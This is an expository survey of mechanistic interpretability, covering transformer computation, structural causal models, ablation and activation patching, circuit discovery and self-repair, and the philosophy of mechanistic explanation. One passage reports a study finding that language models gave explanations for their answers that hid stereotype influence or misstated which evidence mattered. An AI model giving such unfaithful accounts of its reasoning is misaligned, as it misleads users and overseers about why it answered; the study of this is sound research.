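# Mechanistic and causal-graph explanations of neural network computation

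## What has to be explained when a language model produces an output

A language model is a neural network that scores every word or word fragment in its vocabulary by how well it would continue a given text. It computes these scores by arithmetic, mostly multiplication and addition, using a large set of numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights gradually until the scores are good, after which the weights stay fixed. No programmer specifies how the network gets from text to scores, and mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to work this out. Its explanations draw on two traditions that researchers often fail to distinguish. Philosophers of the life sciences explain a system's behaviour by its parts, what they do and how they are organised. Theorists of causation explain an outcome by what would change if a quantity in the system were set to a different value.

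### One sentence through a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a type of network built from a stack of similar layers. GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019, is tiny by today's standards, and researchers in the field have often used it for experiments. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", it scores "Mary" above "John" as the next word. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) set out to explain how it does this.

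A fixed procedure first cuts the text into tokens, which are words, word fragments or punctuation marks. This text has fourteen, one for each word and one for the comma. The network looks up a vector of 768 numbers for each token and adds another vector that encodes the token's position. The sum is the starting value of the residual stream at that position. The residual stream is a running total, and every later step computes something from it and adds the result back.

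GPT-2 small has twelve layers, each with two steps. The first is attention, carried out by twelve attention heads working in parallel. At each position a head computes three short vectors from the residual stream, called the query, the key and the value. It multiplies the query at position $t$ with the keys at $t$ and at all earlier positions $t'$, and turns the results into weights that sum to one:

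$$A_{t,t'} = \mathrm{softmax}_{t'}\left(\frac{q_t \cdot k_{t'}}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}}\right)$$

Here $d_{\text{head}}$ is the length of the short vectors. The head then averages the values with these weights, converts the average back to 768 numbers and adds it to the residual stream at $t$. If a head at the final "to" puts nearly all its weight on "Mary", it adds a vector at "to" computed from the residual stream at "Mary". Attention heads are the only parts of a transformer that move information between positions, so any information that favours "Mary" at the end of the sentence must have arrived through them.

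The second step is a feed-forward block, also called an MLP (multi-layer perceptron), which treats each position separately. It expands the residual stream into a longer list of numbers, passes each through a simple nonlinear function, and compresses the list back to 768. Each entry in the long list is a neuron. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the whole computation as a sum. With $h_0$ for the starting value and $h'_k$ for the stream between the two steps of layer $k$, the final state is

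$$h_{12} = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{12}\left(\mathrm{Attn}_k(h_{k-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_k(h'_k)\right)$$

This is why researchers can ask how much a single head contributed to an output. The formula leaves out layer normalisation, which rescales the stream by an amount that depends on the input, so the contributions add up only if researchers treat the rescaling as fixed.

A final matrix turns the last position's final state into one score, called a logit, for each vocabulary item. Exponentiating the logits and dividing each result by the sum of the results gives probabilities, so the difference between two logits determines the ratio of their probabilities. Across 100,000 sentences like the one above, Wang and colleagues found an average difference of 3.56 in favour of the right name. In a sentence with exactly that difference, "Mary" is about 35 times as probable as "John". The right name was more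 probable than the wrong one in 99.3% of the sentences, but its average probability was 49%, so about half the probability went to other tokens.

The model itself only computes those probabilities, and separate software then picks a token. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, distinguish the model from the system around it, which may sample at random, call tools or run the model many times. The reason a chatbot wrote "Mary" lies partly in that system, but the explanations in this field address only why the model gave "Mary" a high probability.

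The *phenomenon* is the behaviour to be explained, here GPT-2 small's preference for the name that the second clause does not repeat. A *component* is any part of the network proposed as a unit of explanation, such as a neuron, an attention head, a direction in the residual stream (a fixed weighted combination of its 768 numbers), or a piece of the weights. An *activation* is the number or vector that a component holds while the network processes one input. Unlike the weights, activations change from sentence to sentence. An *intervention* sets an activation to a chosen value and lets the rest of the network run as usual. For instance, Wang and colleagues replaced a head's output with its average over sentences containing three unrelated names, then measured how the gap between "Mary" and "John" changed.

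### Why full access is not yet an explanation

Anyone with a copy of GPT-2 small can inspect every number in this account, while biologists have no comparable access to a brain. Even with all these numbers, the model's output still needs an explanation.

Suppose someone answers the question "why Mary?" by printing out every multiplication. The printout is correct, and a reader could recompute the logits from it. But the reader would not learn which steps mattered, and could find out what the model would do with a slightly different sentence only by doing all the arithmetic again. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, argue that any complete mathematical description of a model restates what the network does without identifying the causal pathways from a particular input to a particular output. They call treating such a description as an explanation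 the "Re-description Fallacy", and they would say that "it just predicts the next token" commits the same fallacy.

Brevity is part of what is missing. Ayonrinde and Jaburi tie understanding to compression, because a good explanation lets someone reproduce or predict many observations from a short description. They add that brevity is not enough, because compressing data into a zip file makes it shorter without helping anyone understand it.

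A trained network's computation may have no short description. Lillicrap and Kording argued in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* (2019) that people can understand the code that trains an image classifier, which takes fewer than 100 lines, but nobody can say how the trained network tells a cat from a dog. They compare tic-tac-toe, which has 255,168 possible games but needs only three rules to avoid losing, with Go, for which nobody has found anything similar. Attempts to compress networks trained on ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs, had not got below roughly 100,000 parameters, and even the compressed networks could not be understood by reading them. They suggest this is because such networks store facts about a world full of detail that cannot be compressed.

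This is a serious argument against trying to explain everything a network can do, but it has much less force against explaining one narrow phenomenon. For example, one short procedure would get the Mary sentence right: find the names so far, drop any that occurs twice, and output the one that remains. Experiments can test whether GPT-2 small works that way, though confirming it would not explain the rest of the model.

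### Three questions in one

The question "Why did the model favour Mary?" can be about a particular prompt, a kind of task, or the model's history, and each version requires different evidence.

Someone who asks about this prompt wants to know which activations raised the logit for "Mary" on this one run. Barez and colleagues describe a line of work that looks for these activations by tracing how features (roughly, meaningful patterns of activation) feed into each other on a single input. The result is a query-level circuit, where a circuit is a subgraph of the network's computation that is supposed to produce a given behaviour.

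Explaining how a model performs a kind of task requires many prompts. Researchers look for what Barez and colleagues call a capability circuit, a set of components that reproduces the model's performance over a whole dataset. This explanation can differ from that of a single output, since a head may matter a great deal on average but hardly at all for a particular sentence. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) states that a mechanistic explanation is always relative to a behaviour and to a distribution of examples.

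That condition matters a great deal in practice. Wang and colleagues built their sentences from 15 templates, so their explanation covers sentences of that kind, and applying it to others is extrapolation. They replaced a head's output with its average over sentences with three unrelated names, which erased the information about which name was which but kept the information that a name belonged in that place. They also scored the results by the gap between the two names. Both choices suit the question "why Mary rather than John?" but do little to answer "why a name at all, rather than *the* or *his*?", which is an equally reasonable question about the same output.

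An explanation may also address how training produced the ability. One approach, training-data attribution, estimates which training documents made an output more likely. Lillicrap and Kording thought learning was more promising to study in general, because architectures, objectives and learning rules are compact enough to communicate and engineers can use them to decide what to change. But explaining the training does not explain how the trained model computes its output. Barez and colleagues point out that two models with identical behaviour may compute it differently, one by a robust method and the other by a brittle shortcut. They also do not count data attribution as mechanistic analysis proper, because it traces behaviour to the data without examining the internal computation. However, researchers now often use the internals to guess where a behaviour came from and the data to check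 the guess.

### Two approaches and the point at issue

The causal-graph approach rests on interventionism, the view that causes are the factors whose manipulation would change the effect. On the usual test, as Millière and Buckner give it, $X$ is a direct cause of $Y$ if and only if some possible intervention on $X$ would change $Y$, or the probabilities of its values, while every other variable stays fixed. To explain an output, a researcher chooses a set of variables, intervenes on them to find which depend on which, draws the arrows, and reports what the output would have been if some variable had taken another value. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) recommends using the vocabulary of causal inference for such claims because it makes researchers state which variables they posit and which interventions define the relations between them. Researchers can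 state both without deciding whether the variables pick out parts of the network.

For the new mechanists, philosophers who have held since the 1990s that many sciences explain by describing mechanisms, an explanation has to describe a system's parts. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) summarises their view of a mechanism as a set of entities and activities organised to produce or maintain a phenomenon. In a mechanical clock, for example, the hands move because a spring drives a train of gears, and a good explanation identifies the gears, describes what each one does and shows how they mesh. An equivalent explanation for the Mary sentence would identify components of GPT-2 small, describe what each one does and show how the output of one becomes the input of the next.

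Mechanistic and causal-graph explanations rely on the same experiments but differ in which variables they allow. A causal graph can include any variable that one can intervene on, whereas a mechanism is supposed to have real parts. For example, a researcher can choose a random direction in the residual stream, set the activation along it to any value, and measure the effect on the logits, which will usually be small but not zero. The direction therefore qualifies as a variable in a causal graph, and an arrow from it to the output would be correct. Yet few people would call it a part of the network in the way that a gear is part of a clock.

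Researchers who want mechanisms disagree about how strict the standard for a "real" one should be. Ayonrinde and Jaburi hold that a trained network contains one idealised explanation of its own behaviour. In their view, a researcher's account is faithful to the extent that its intermediate steps match the network's activations layer by layer, and producing the same outputs is not enough. Williams and colleagues reject the search for a single true decomposition. Biologists, similarly, study organs, cells and molecules without assuming that only one of these levels contains the real mechanisms.

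The biological comparison works well when parts nest, as cells do in organs, but less well when two decompositions at the same scale cut across each other, as seems to happen in networks. Sparse autoencoders, for example, are auxiliary networks that rewrite an activation as a combination of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. The features they find are often easier to interpret than neurons, but *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) notes that these features do not form a unique decomposition and concludes that they are underdetermined as mechanisms. Williams and colleagues would judge rival decompositions by how well they support causal understanding, prediction and intervention for a given purpose. This policy is sensible, but it brings the mechanist's position quite close to the view that a useful causal graph is enough.

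### What "mechanistic interpretability" means

The name of the field doesn't settle which kind of explanation its studies give. *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) describes four uses of the term. The narrow technical sense means research that explains a network through its causal mechanisms. The broad technical sense includes any work that describes a model's internals, with or without causal tests. The narrow cultural sense covers work from a particular community, many of whose members joined out of concern about the risks of AI. The broad cultural sense covers all interpretability research.

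Chris Olah coined the term "mechanistic interpretability" for work on image classifiers that he and others published from 2020 onwards. He wanted to distinguish the study of circuits from saliency methods, which highlight the pixels that most affect an output. When researchers extended this work to language models, others had already been analysing the internals of such models for years, and it became hard to draw technical boundaries between the two lines of work. Saphra and Wiegreffe point out that Neel Nanda, a leading researcher in the field, classed activation patching (copying an activation from one run into another) as mechanistic in a popular 2022 guide, but credited it to a paper he classed as not mechanistic.

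Even the narrow technical sense of "mechanistic" leaves open the philosophical question of whether an explanation must identify real parts of the network. Saphra and Wiegreffe define a causal mechanism as a function in a causal model that maps some variables to others, which is the causal-graph notion and does not mention parts. Some researchers also require a complete causal pathway from input to output, which most early work in the field does not provide, but this is still only a requirement on the causal graph. Barez and colleagues require a study to engage with the model's internals and to support causal claims by intervening. Ayonrinde and Jaburi require real entities as well. A study showing that resetting some direction in the residual stream turns "Mary" into "John" is therefore mechanistic by Barez and colleagues' criteria, whatever that direction is, but by Ayonrinde and Jaburi's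 definition it is mechanistic only if the direction is something the network really has.

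## Treating the network as a causal graph

### The computation as a structural causal model

A structural causal model is a set of variables, each with a function that computes its value from the values of its direct causes. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) applies Judea Pearl's standard definition to language models. In this definition, a model has four parts, $\langle U, V, F, P(u) \rangle$. The exogenous variables $U$ are conditions that nothing in the model explains, and $P(u)$ is their probability distribution. The endogenous variables $V$ get their values from the functions in $F$, with $v_i = f_i(\mathrm{pa}_i)$, where $\mathrm{pa}_i$ stands for the values of the direct causes, or parents, of $V_i$. The causal graph has an arrow from each parent to its child.

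Three equations are enough for an example:

$$h_1 = x, \qquad h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x - h_1), \qquad y = h_1 + h_2$$

ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and sets negative ones to zero. The variable $x$ is exogenous, and $h_1$, $h_2$ and $y$ are endogenous. With $x = 1$, $h_1$ is 1, $h_2$ is 0 and $y$ is 1.

A hard intervention, written $\mathrm{do}(h_1 = 0)$, replaces the function for $h_1$ with the constant 0. The arrow from $x$ to $h_1$ disappears, the other functions stay the same, and the new value passes on to $h_2$ and $y$. A soft intervention changes the function without fixing the value, for instance by halving $h_1$.

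A transformer fits this definition with almost no changes. The prompt is exogenous, the activations and logits are endogenous, and the trained weights determine the functions. An attention head has arrows through the residual stream to everything in later layers at its own position. Attention carries the head's influence to later positions but never to earlier ones. McGrath and colleagues stress that this graph describes the network's arithmetic and does not imply that the network has learned a causal model of anything in its training data.

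The reason for calling these arrows causal comes from interventionism, an account of causation that the philosopher James Woodward developed in most detail. Millière and Buckner, in *Interventionist Methods for Interpreting Deep Neural Networks*, contrast it with views on which regular succession or correlation is enough for causation. The contrast matters for probes, which are small classifiers trained to read a property of the input off a network's activations. A successful probe shows only that an activation carries information about the property. If someone throws block letters into a pond, a good enough decoder might recover the word from the ripples, but nothing in the pond uses that information. To find out whether a network's later layers use the information a probe detects, researchers have to change the activation and see whether the output changes.

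*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) uses Pearl's three-step ladder to sort interpretability claims. The lowest step covers associations, such as activations at some layer predicting whether a model will refuse a harmful request. The middle step covers the effects of interventions, such as a change in how often the model refuses when those activations are reset. The top step covers counterfactuals about individual cases, such as a prompt on which the model complied but would have refused if a certain activation had been different. Evidence from one step does not justify a claim on the step above.

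Counterfactuals, the top step, are easier to test in a network than almost anywhere else, because anyone can rerun the same prompt with one activation changed. As McGrath and colleagues point out, experimenters know the full causal model, can intervene as often as they like and can read every variable, which is nearly the opposite of the situation in most causal research. Counterfactuals about concepts are harder. To test what the model would have done had it represented the request as harmful, for example, someone must first find which activations correspond to that representation.

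### Total, direct and indirect effects

In the three-equation example, setting $h_1$ to 0 leaves $y$ at 1 because $h_2$ becomes $\mathrm{ReLU}(1 - 0) = 1$ and compensates for the change. If a researcher also holds $h_2$ at its original value of 0, $y$ falls to 0.

| Run, with $x = 1$ | $h_1$ | $h_2$ | $y$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| $h_1$ set to 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| $h_1$ set to 0, $h_2$ held at 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
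| $h_1$ left at 1, $h_2$ set to 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The *total effect* of changing a variable $Z$ from $z$ to $z'$, on an outcome $Y$ and in a context $u$, lets the change spread freely:

$$TE = Y(u \mid \mathrm{do}(Z = z')) - Y(u \mid \mathrm{do}(Z = z))$$

For $h_1$ it is $1 - 1 = 0$. The *direct effect* changes $Z$ but holds all the other variables $M$ at the values $m(u)$ that they had in the undisturbed run:

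$$DE = Y(u \mid \mathrm{do}(Z = z', M = m(u))) - Y(u \mid \mathrm{do}(Z = z))$$

For $h_1$ it is $0 - 1 = -1$. The *indirect effect* is the change in $Y$ when $Z$ keeps its original value but the variables between $Z$ and $Y$ take the values they would have if $Z$ had changed. In the last row of the table, it is $2 - 1 = +1$. The direct and indirect effects add up to the total effect here because $y$ is a plain sum, but they may not in a network with nonlinear steps after the intervention.

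The example also shows why Woodward's test for a direct cause requires every other variable to stay fixed. Without that condition, someone who changed $h_1$ from 1 to 0 would conclude that $h_1$ has no effect on $y$. Any value of $h_1$ below 1 leaves $y$ at 1, but setting $h_1$ to 2 raises $y$ to 2, so a finding of no effect applies only to the change that was tested.

The names of these quantities vary between papers. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2024) uses "indirect effect" for what McGrath and colleagues call the total effect, with the sign reversed. To measure either one, a researcher sets one component to another value and lets the rest of the network run. Mueller and colleagues treat the input as the cause and the component as a mediator, a variable on the path from cause to outcome, so they interpret the result as the part of the input's effect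 that passes through that component. Causal mediation analysis is the general name for this way of dividing up an effect.

Researchers can approximate a head's direct effect on the logit for "Mary" without running the model again. They take the head's output at the last position, keep the final normalisation at its original value and multiply by the matrix that produces the logits. The entry for "Mary" in the result is the amount the head itself adds to that logit. Only components at the last position can have a direct effect, since those at other positions can affect the output only through an attention head.

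### Ablation, patching and automated search

Researchers ablate a component by removing its contribution and measuring how the output changes. They usually measure the change in the logit of the correct token, the gap between two logits, or the loss. Cirillo, Amerini and Cavallaro (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, list three replacements for the component's activation $f(x)$: zeros, its average over a dataset, and its value $f(\tilde{x})$ on another input $\tilde{x}$. Researchers usually call the third option resample ablation when they pick $\tilde{x}$ at random.

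The choice of ablation method can change the result. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) found that zero ablation could raise the correct token's logit even when the ablated head had contributed positively to it. Zeroing the head shrank the residual stream, and because the final normalisation divides by the stream's size, the remaining contents were scaled up. They also warn that an ablation can put the network into a state that no input would produce. Training does not optimise the model's behaviour in such states.

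Activation patching takes the replacement from a second input that differs from the first in one chosen respect. For the Mary sentence the steps are:

1. Run the model on the original sentence, in which John gives the drink, and record the logits.
2. Run it on a version in which Mary gives the drink, so that the right answer is "John", and store the activations.
3. Run the original sentence again, overwrite one head's output with the stored one, and let everything after it recompute.
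4. Measure how far the gap between "Mary" and "John" has moved.

A large movement means that this head's output depends on who gives the drink and that the rest of the network uses the difference. Cirillo and colleagues applied the method to a transformer that classifies sounds. They stored its activations on a recording of a vacuum cleaner, then inserted them, one feed-forward block at a time, while the model processed a recording of rain. Replacing the first block's output raised the "vacuum cleaner" logit from 0.002 to 7.753 and changed the classification. Replacing the output of either of the next two blocks also changed the classification.

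The result can depend on the direction of the patch. Consider the three-equation model with a second input, $x = 0$, for which all the variables are 0. As before, patching $h_1 = 0$ into the run with $x = 1$ leaves $y$ unchanged. But patching $h_1 = 1$ into the run with $x = 0$ raises $y$ from 0 to 1, because $h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(0 - 1)$ stays at 0. $h_1$ therefore looks irrelevant to $y$ in the first experiment and fully responsible for it in the second.

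Path patching tests a single route. The researcher stores a sender's activation from the second input, reruns the first input, and passes the stored value to one receiver while every other component gets the sender's original value. In the small model, passing $h_1 = 0$ only to $y$ gives $y = 0$, and passing it only to $h_2$ gives $y = 2$. These are the direct and indirect effects from the table.

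Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, made this kind of cut using sentences like the Mary one. When they deleted the heads that copy the right name, certain later heads contributed more to that name. When they instead removed the copying heads' output only from those later heads' input, the increase almost disappeared. Losing the direct signal from the copying heads was therefore not enough to cause the increase.

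Patching each component needs a run for each component. Attribution patching estimates all the results at once, from one run on each input and one gradient computation:

$$\Delta M \approx \frac{\partial M}{\partial f(x)} \cdot \left(f(\tilde{x}) - f(x)\right)$$

Here $M$ is the output measure. The formula assumes that the slope at the original activation stays constant, so it is inaccurate where the network is nonlinear. In the small model, it estimates the effect of setting $h_1$ to 0 as $-1$ (with the usual convention that ReLU has slope 0 at 0), but the true total effect is 0.

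Automated circuit search applies such tests to the whole graph. The best-known algorithm is ACDC, short for Automatic Circuit Discovery, which Conmy and colleagues published in 2023. It starts with all the arrows and works backwards from the output. For each arrow, it substitutes the value from a second input, compares the new output probabilities with the original ones, and deletes the arrow if the difference is below a threshold the researcher sets. The remaining arrows form the circuit. A faster method, edge attribution patching, scores arrows with the gradient estimate instead.

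On the small model, with $x = 1$ as the input and $x = 0$ as the source of replacements, this procedure would keep the route from $x$ through $h_1$ to $y$. It would delete the arrow from $h_2$ to $y$, since $h_2$ is 0 in both runs. The resulting circuit gets the right output, but it wrongly predicts the effect of removing $h_1$.

### Self-repair in trained models

Trained language models have the same problem. McGrath and colleagues studied a 7-billion-parameter model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family, using 1,209 prompts that ask for a fact, such as which sport an athlete plays. For each prompt, they measured every layer's direct effect on the logit of the model's most probable next token. They then ablated layers one at a time, replacing each layer's activations with those from 15 other prompts, and measured the total effect on the same logit.

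For most prompts and layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect. One would expect it to be at least as large, since an ablation removes the layer's own contribution and may also break something downstream. In one example, ablating the attention heads of layer 18 made those of layer 20 contribute more. Late MLP blocks, which normally push the leading token's logit down, also pushed it down less. These responses were strongest in the middle layers, where they restored about 70% of the lost logits. McGrath and colleagues named the takeover by other attention layers the Hydra effect.

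Wang and colleagues had seen similar backup behaviour in GPT-2 small and suspected that dropout caused it. Dropout is a training method that switches off random parts of a network so that it learns not to rely on any one of them. It cannot be the general explanation, because the Chinchilla model shows the behaviour and was trained without dropout.

Because removing a whole layer is a large change, Rushing and Nanda repeated the measurement with single heads, on ordinary text and in several model families. If a head adds 0.5 to the right token's logit and ablating it lowers that logit by only 0.2, they count the remaining 0.3 as self-repair. They found self-repair in many late heads, but the amount varied greatly from token to token, and sometimes the model did better without the head. By their rough estimate, the final normalisation compensated for about 30% of a head's direct effect, as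 a side effect of dividing by a smaller number after the ablation. They concluded that self-repair probably has no single explanation.

In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) removed the three heads in GPT-2 small that do most to copy the right name to the output in sentences like the Mary one. On their prompts, the gap between the two names fell only from 2.57 logits to 2.29, while eight other heads roughly tripled their joint contribution, from 0.57 to 1.68 logits. Freezing those eight at their original outputs shrank the gap by a further 0.57. Removing both groups at once did 1.9 times as much damage as the two separate effects added together.

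Gong and colleagues also prove that tests on the undamaged model can miss a backup completely. For example, the sum for $y$ in the small model could include a third term, $h_3$, that is always 0. While $h_1$ is in place, $h_2$ and $h_3$ have the same activation and gradient, and removing either has no effect. Once $h_1$ is gone, removing $h_2$ changes $y$ by 1, but removing $h_3$ still has no effect. Their method therefore ranks heads by how much the effect of ablating them grows once a given set of heads is missing. It ranked a known backup head above another head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the undamaged model.

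Gong and colleagues tested whether any large disturbance would make the rest of the network shift in about this way. They removed sets of three other heads, chosen to disturb the output by a similar amount, and the known backups no longer stood out. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) reports a similar result for an image model, where compensation depended on what the missing block had computed and the size of the disturbance did not explain it.

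"Repair" may not be the right word. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that nothing switches on when a component is removed. Rushing and Nanda give a simple case where this would be true. An early component adds an amount $x$ to a logit, and a later one responds by subtracting $0.7x$. Deleting the early component lowers the logit by only $0.3x$, because the later component, still following the same rule, stops subtracting.

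To test this idea, Ahmad and colleagues asked four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters whether factual statements were true. In each model, one or two neurons carried over half of the effect on the verdict. Instead of deleting these neurons, they moved their activations in steps from the value for the original statement ($\lambda = 1$) to the value for a matching statement with the opposite truth value ($\lambda = -1$). At each step they measured the contribution $E_r$ of other parts of the network, and fitted a line:

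$$E_r(\lambda) = \mathrm{own}_r + \gamma_r \lambda$$

Most of the responses were close to straight lines, whereas a part that switches on when the signal is lost should stay flat and then rise. Lines fitted to three steps predicted the steps in between fairly well. Of 81 later neurons and directions, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero. The slope was negative for 52 of these, meaning they supported the verdict more as the main signal weakened.

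This is good evidence that much of the compensation is a fixed response already present before the damage, at least for one task and for parts that the researchers chose because those parts write words related to truth. It does not show that every backup works against the output in the undamaged model. A negative slope is compatible with a positive contribution, and the eight heads that Gong and colleagues studied were already adding 0.57 logits before any damage.

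The amount of repair also depends on the model. Gupta and colleagues compared six models of the Pythia family, from 410 million to 12 billion parameters, all trained on the same data in the same order. They split the harm $H$ that reaches the output into four terms:

$$H = D - R - B - N$$

$D$ is the direct contribution lost with the ablated heads. $R$ is what the network regains because heads that normally suppress the leading name do so less. $B$ is the net change in all other heads and MLP blocks, and $N$ is the change due to the final normalisation. When $D$ was 0.5 logits, the smallest model recovered all of it and ended slightly above its original score, while the largest ended about 0.38 logits below its original score. This is partly because the largest model had less to regain. Before the ablation, its heads suppressed the right name by only 0.2 logits, compared with about 1.1 in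 the smallest model.

Even in the largest model, the later heads responded, though their changes added up to only 0.07 logits. When Gupta and colleagues prevented the heads that responded most from changing, the harm rose by about 0.30 logits. Sizeable changes in opposite directions can cancel to leave a small sum, but the researchers have not yet tested whether that happens here. They also have only one trained model of each size, and all their prompts follow the Mary pattern. The 6.9-billion-parameter model recovered roughly a third of a loss of about 0.83 logits, compared with 70% in the Chinchilla model of about the same size. But McGrath and colleagues removed whole layers and tested factual recall, so the two figures measure different things.

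A small total effect is therefore only weak evidence against drawing an arrow in a causal graph. Rushing and Nanda are fairly unworried about this, because repair is usually incomplete and a few components matter far more than the rest, so a search will still find most of the important ones. It is more likely to miss borderline components. McGrath and colleagues raise the harder question of whether a layer is the cause of an output that another layer would have produced anyway. Interventions can establish that one layer produced the output and that the other would have, but researchers still have to decide which fact explains why the model answered "Mary".

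### Graphs of concepts in the input

Researchers can also use causal graphs without looking inside the model. The variables are then concepts in the input, the model is a single function from text to output, and an intervention rewrites the text to change one concept. Mueller and colleagues note that much early interpretability work intervened on inputs, before interest moved to internal components. Their example of a refusal shows why it is still useful to ask which input concept caused an output. A model may refuse a request because the request is toxic, or because it mentions a demographic group that often comes up in toxic text, and only the first reason is likely to generalise well.

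If $f$ is the model and $x_{C=c}$ a text in which concept $C$ has the value $c$, the effect of changing the concept is

$$f(x_{C=c'}) - f(x_{C=c})$$

Measuring this effect requires pairs of texts that differ only in $C$. CEBaB, a benchmark that Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues published in 2022, provides such pairs for restaurant reviews. People rewrote short reviews to change one aspect, for instance by turning a complaint about the food into praise, while keeping the comments on service, noise and ambience the same. The change in a model's sentiment rating is an estimate of the concept's effect, and the benchmark scores explanation methods by how closely they match that estimate.

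Matton, Ness and colleagues used the same idea in *Walk the Talk?* (2025) to check the reasons that language models give for their answers. A second language model changes one concept in a question, such as a person's gender or a symptom, and a statistical model estimates how much each concept influences the answer. They call an explanation faithful if the concepts it presents as influential are the ones that affect the answer. They found that some explanations hid the influence of a stereotype on questions about social bias, and that some were misleading about which evidence had influenced the answer on medical questions.

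The rewriting is the weak point, because Woodward requires an intervention on $X$ to affect $Y$ only by way of $X$, and a review rewritten to describe better food may also be longer or more cheerful. Joshi and colleagues point out more generally that if sentiment and topic always change together in the available texts, no method can separate their effects. By contrast, researchers can specify an intervention on an activation exactly, but they often do not know what it means.

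Input interventions also cannot show how a model computes its output. In the three-equation example, $y$ always equals $x$. Someone who can change only $x$ cannot distinguish this model from one that copies $x$ directly to $y$, and therefore cannot discover the backup.

### What the graph leaves open

All these methods need a list of variables. Mueller and colleagues say that a network's full computation graph is usually too large to serve as an explanation, so researchers merge or drop nodes until people can read the graph. A node can be anything from a whole layer's output to a single neuron. It can also be a set of neurons, and a layer with $n$ neurons has $2^n$ such sets. If the nodes are directions, there are infinitely many candidates, and researchers need an extra tool, such as a sparse autoencoder, to choose among them.

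The self-repair experiments used causal graphs with different kinds of nodes. McGrath and colleagues ablated layers, though they conceded that layers were probably too coarse to capture everything relevant. Gong and colleagues worked with heads, and Ahmad and colleagues with single neurons and directions computed from the weights. Each graph correctly describes what would happen under interventions on its own nodes. But the descriptions differ in substance, since at the level of layers one attention block takes over from another, while many of the neurons and directions had been opposing the signal from the start.

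A causal graph also does not distinguish between kinds of node. The scaling factor in the final normalisation qualifies as a variable, just as a random direction in the residual stream does, and it even accounts for some of the self-repair. But it rescales all logits equally and contains nothing specific to names, so it is at least odd to list it among the parts that produce "Mary".

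## Explaining by parts, activities and organisation

What counts as a part determines whether the scaling factor in the final normalisation is one of the parts that explain GPT-2 small's preference for "Mary". The new mechanists have a detailed account of what a part is, but they developed it for cells and brains. They were reacting to an older view that scientists explain an event by deriving it from a law.

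Bechtel and Abrahamsen, in *Explanation* (2005), give an example of what that view misses. When cells extract energy from food, they consume oxygen and produce ATP, the molecule that stores the energy, in a 1:3 ratio. Calling this ratio a law describes what happens without explaining it. The ratio holds because the reaction that makes ATP occurs three times in the sequence of reactions that ends in water. Biologists also seem to look for mechanisms rather than laws. Bechtel and Abrahamsen found 302 journal articles with both "mechanism" and "protein synthesis" in the title, and none with "law" and "protein synthesis".

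### Things and what they do

Machamer, Darden and Craver (2000), in *Thinking About Mechanisms*, define mechanisms as "entities and activities organized such that they are productive of regular changes" from a starting condition to a finishing one. Entities are the things in a mechanism, and activities are what those things do. Their main example is depolarisation, in which the inside of a nerve cell goes from about −70 millivolts relative to the outside to a peak of about +50:

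1. At the start, the concentration of sodium ions differs across the cell's membrane, and protein channels in the membrane are closed. Each channel has a corkscrew-shaped segment with evenly spaced positive charges.
2. A change in voltage spreads along the cell and repels these charges, which rotates the corkscrew and opens a pore.
3. Hairpin-shaped pieces of the protein move into the pore, and their charges make it selective for sodium.
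4. Sodium ions move through the pore into the cell, and the inside becomes more positive.

Much of the explanation is in how the parts are arranged. The channel has to cross the membrane, its charges have to sit where the voltage can push them, and the pore has to open before any ions can pass. *Mechanisms in Science* (2015), which Craver co-wrote for the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, contrasts organised systems with aggregates, whose properties are sums of the properties of their parts. A list of how much each head adds directly to the logit for "Mary" describes an aggregate in this sense. The list becomes part of a mechanistic explanation once someone shows how earlier heads produce the information that later heads use.

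Machamer and colleagues emphasise activities most. If someone draws a mechanism as A → B → C, each arrow should stand for an activity such as repelling, rotating or binding, and the explanation has a gap wherever nobody can name the activity. In a structural causal model, an arrow from B to C means only that some intervention on B would change C. Patching can justify such an arrow by establishing that a head's output affects the logit for "Mary". A mechanist also wants to know what the head does, for instance that it copies the name it attends to.

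This demand is attractive but leaves a lot to intuition. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, critics complain that accounts based on activities never explain what an activity is, or how causes relate to what is relevant in an explanation. The same worry applies to neural networks, where "copying" is a researcher's description of some matrix multiplications, and other verbs might describe them equally well.

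Bechtel and Abrahamsen similarly define a mechanism as a structure that performs a function because of its parts, their operations and their organisation. They prefer "operation" because it draws attention to what a part acts on, as an enzyme acts on a substrate. They also worry that describing mechanisms as having a start and a finish makes them sound like production lines, when many contain feedback. For example, cells turn the compound pyruvate into acetyl-CoA, and when acetyl-CoA accumulates, it inhibits the enzyme that makes pyruvate. A transformer has no such loop while it computes the scores for one token, so the start-to-finish description fits it better than it fits most cells. A loop appears only when the surrounding software adds the chosen token to the text and runs the model again.

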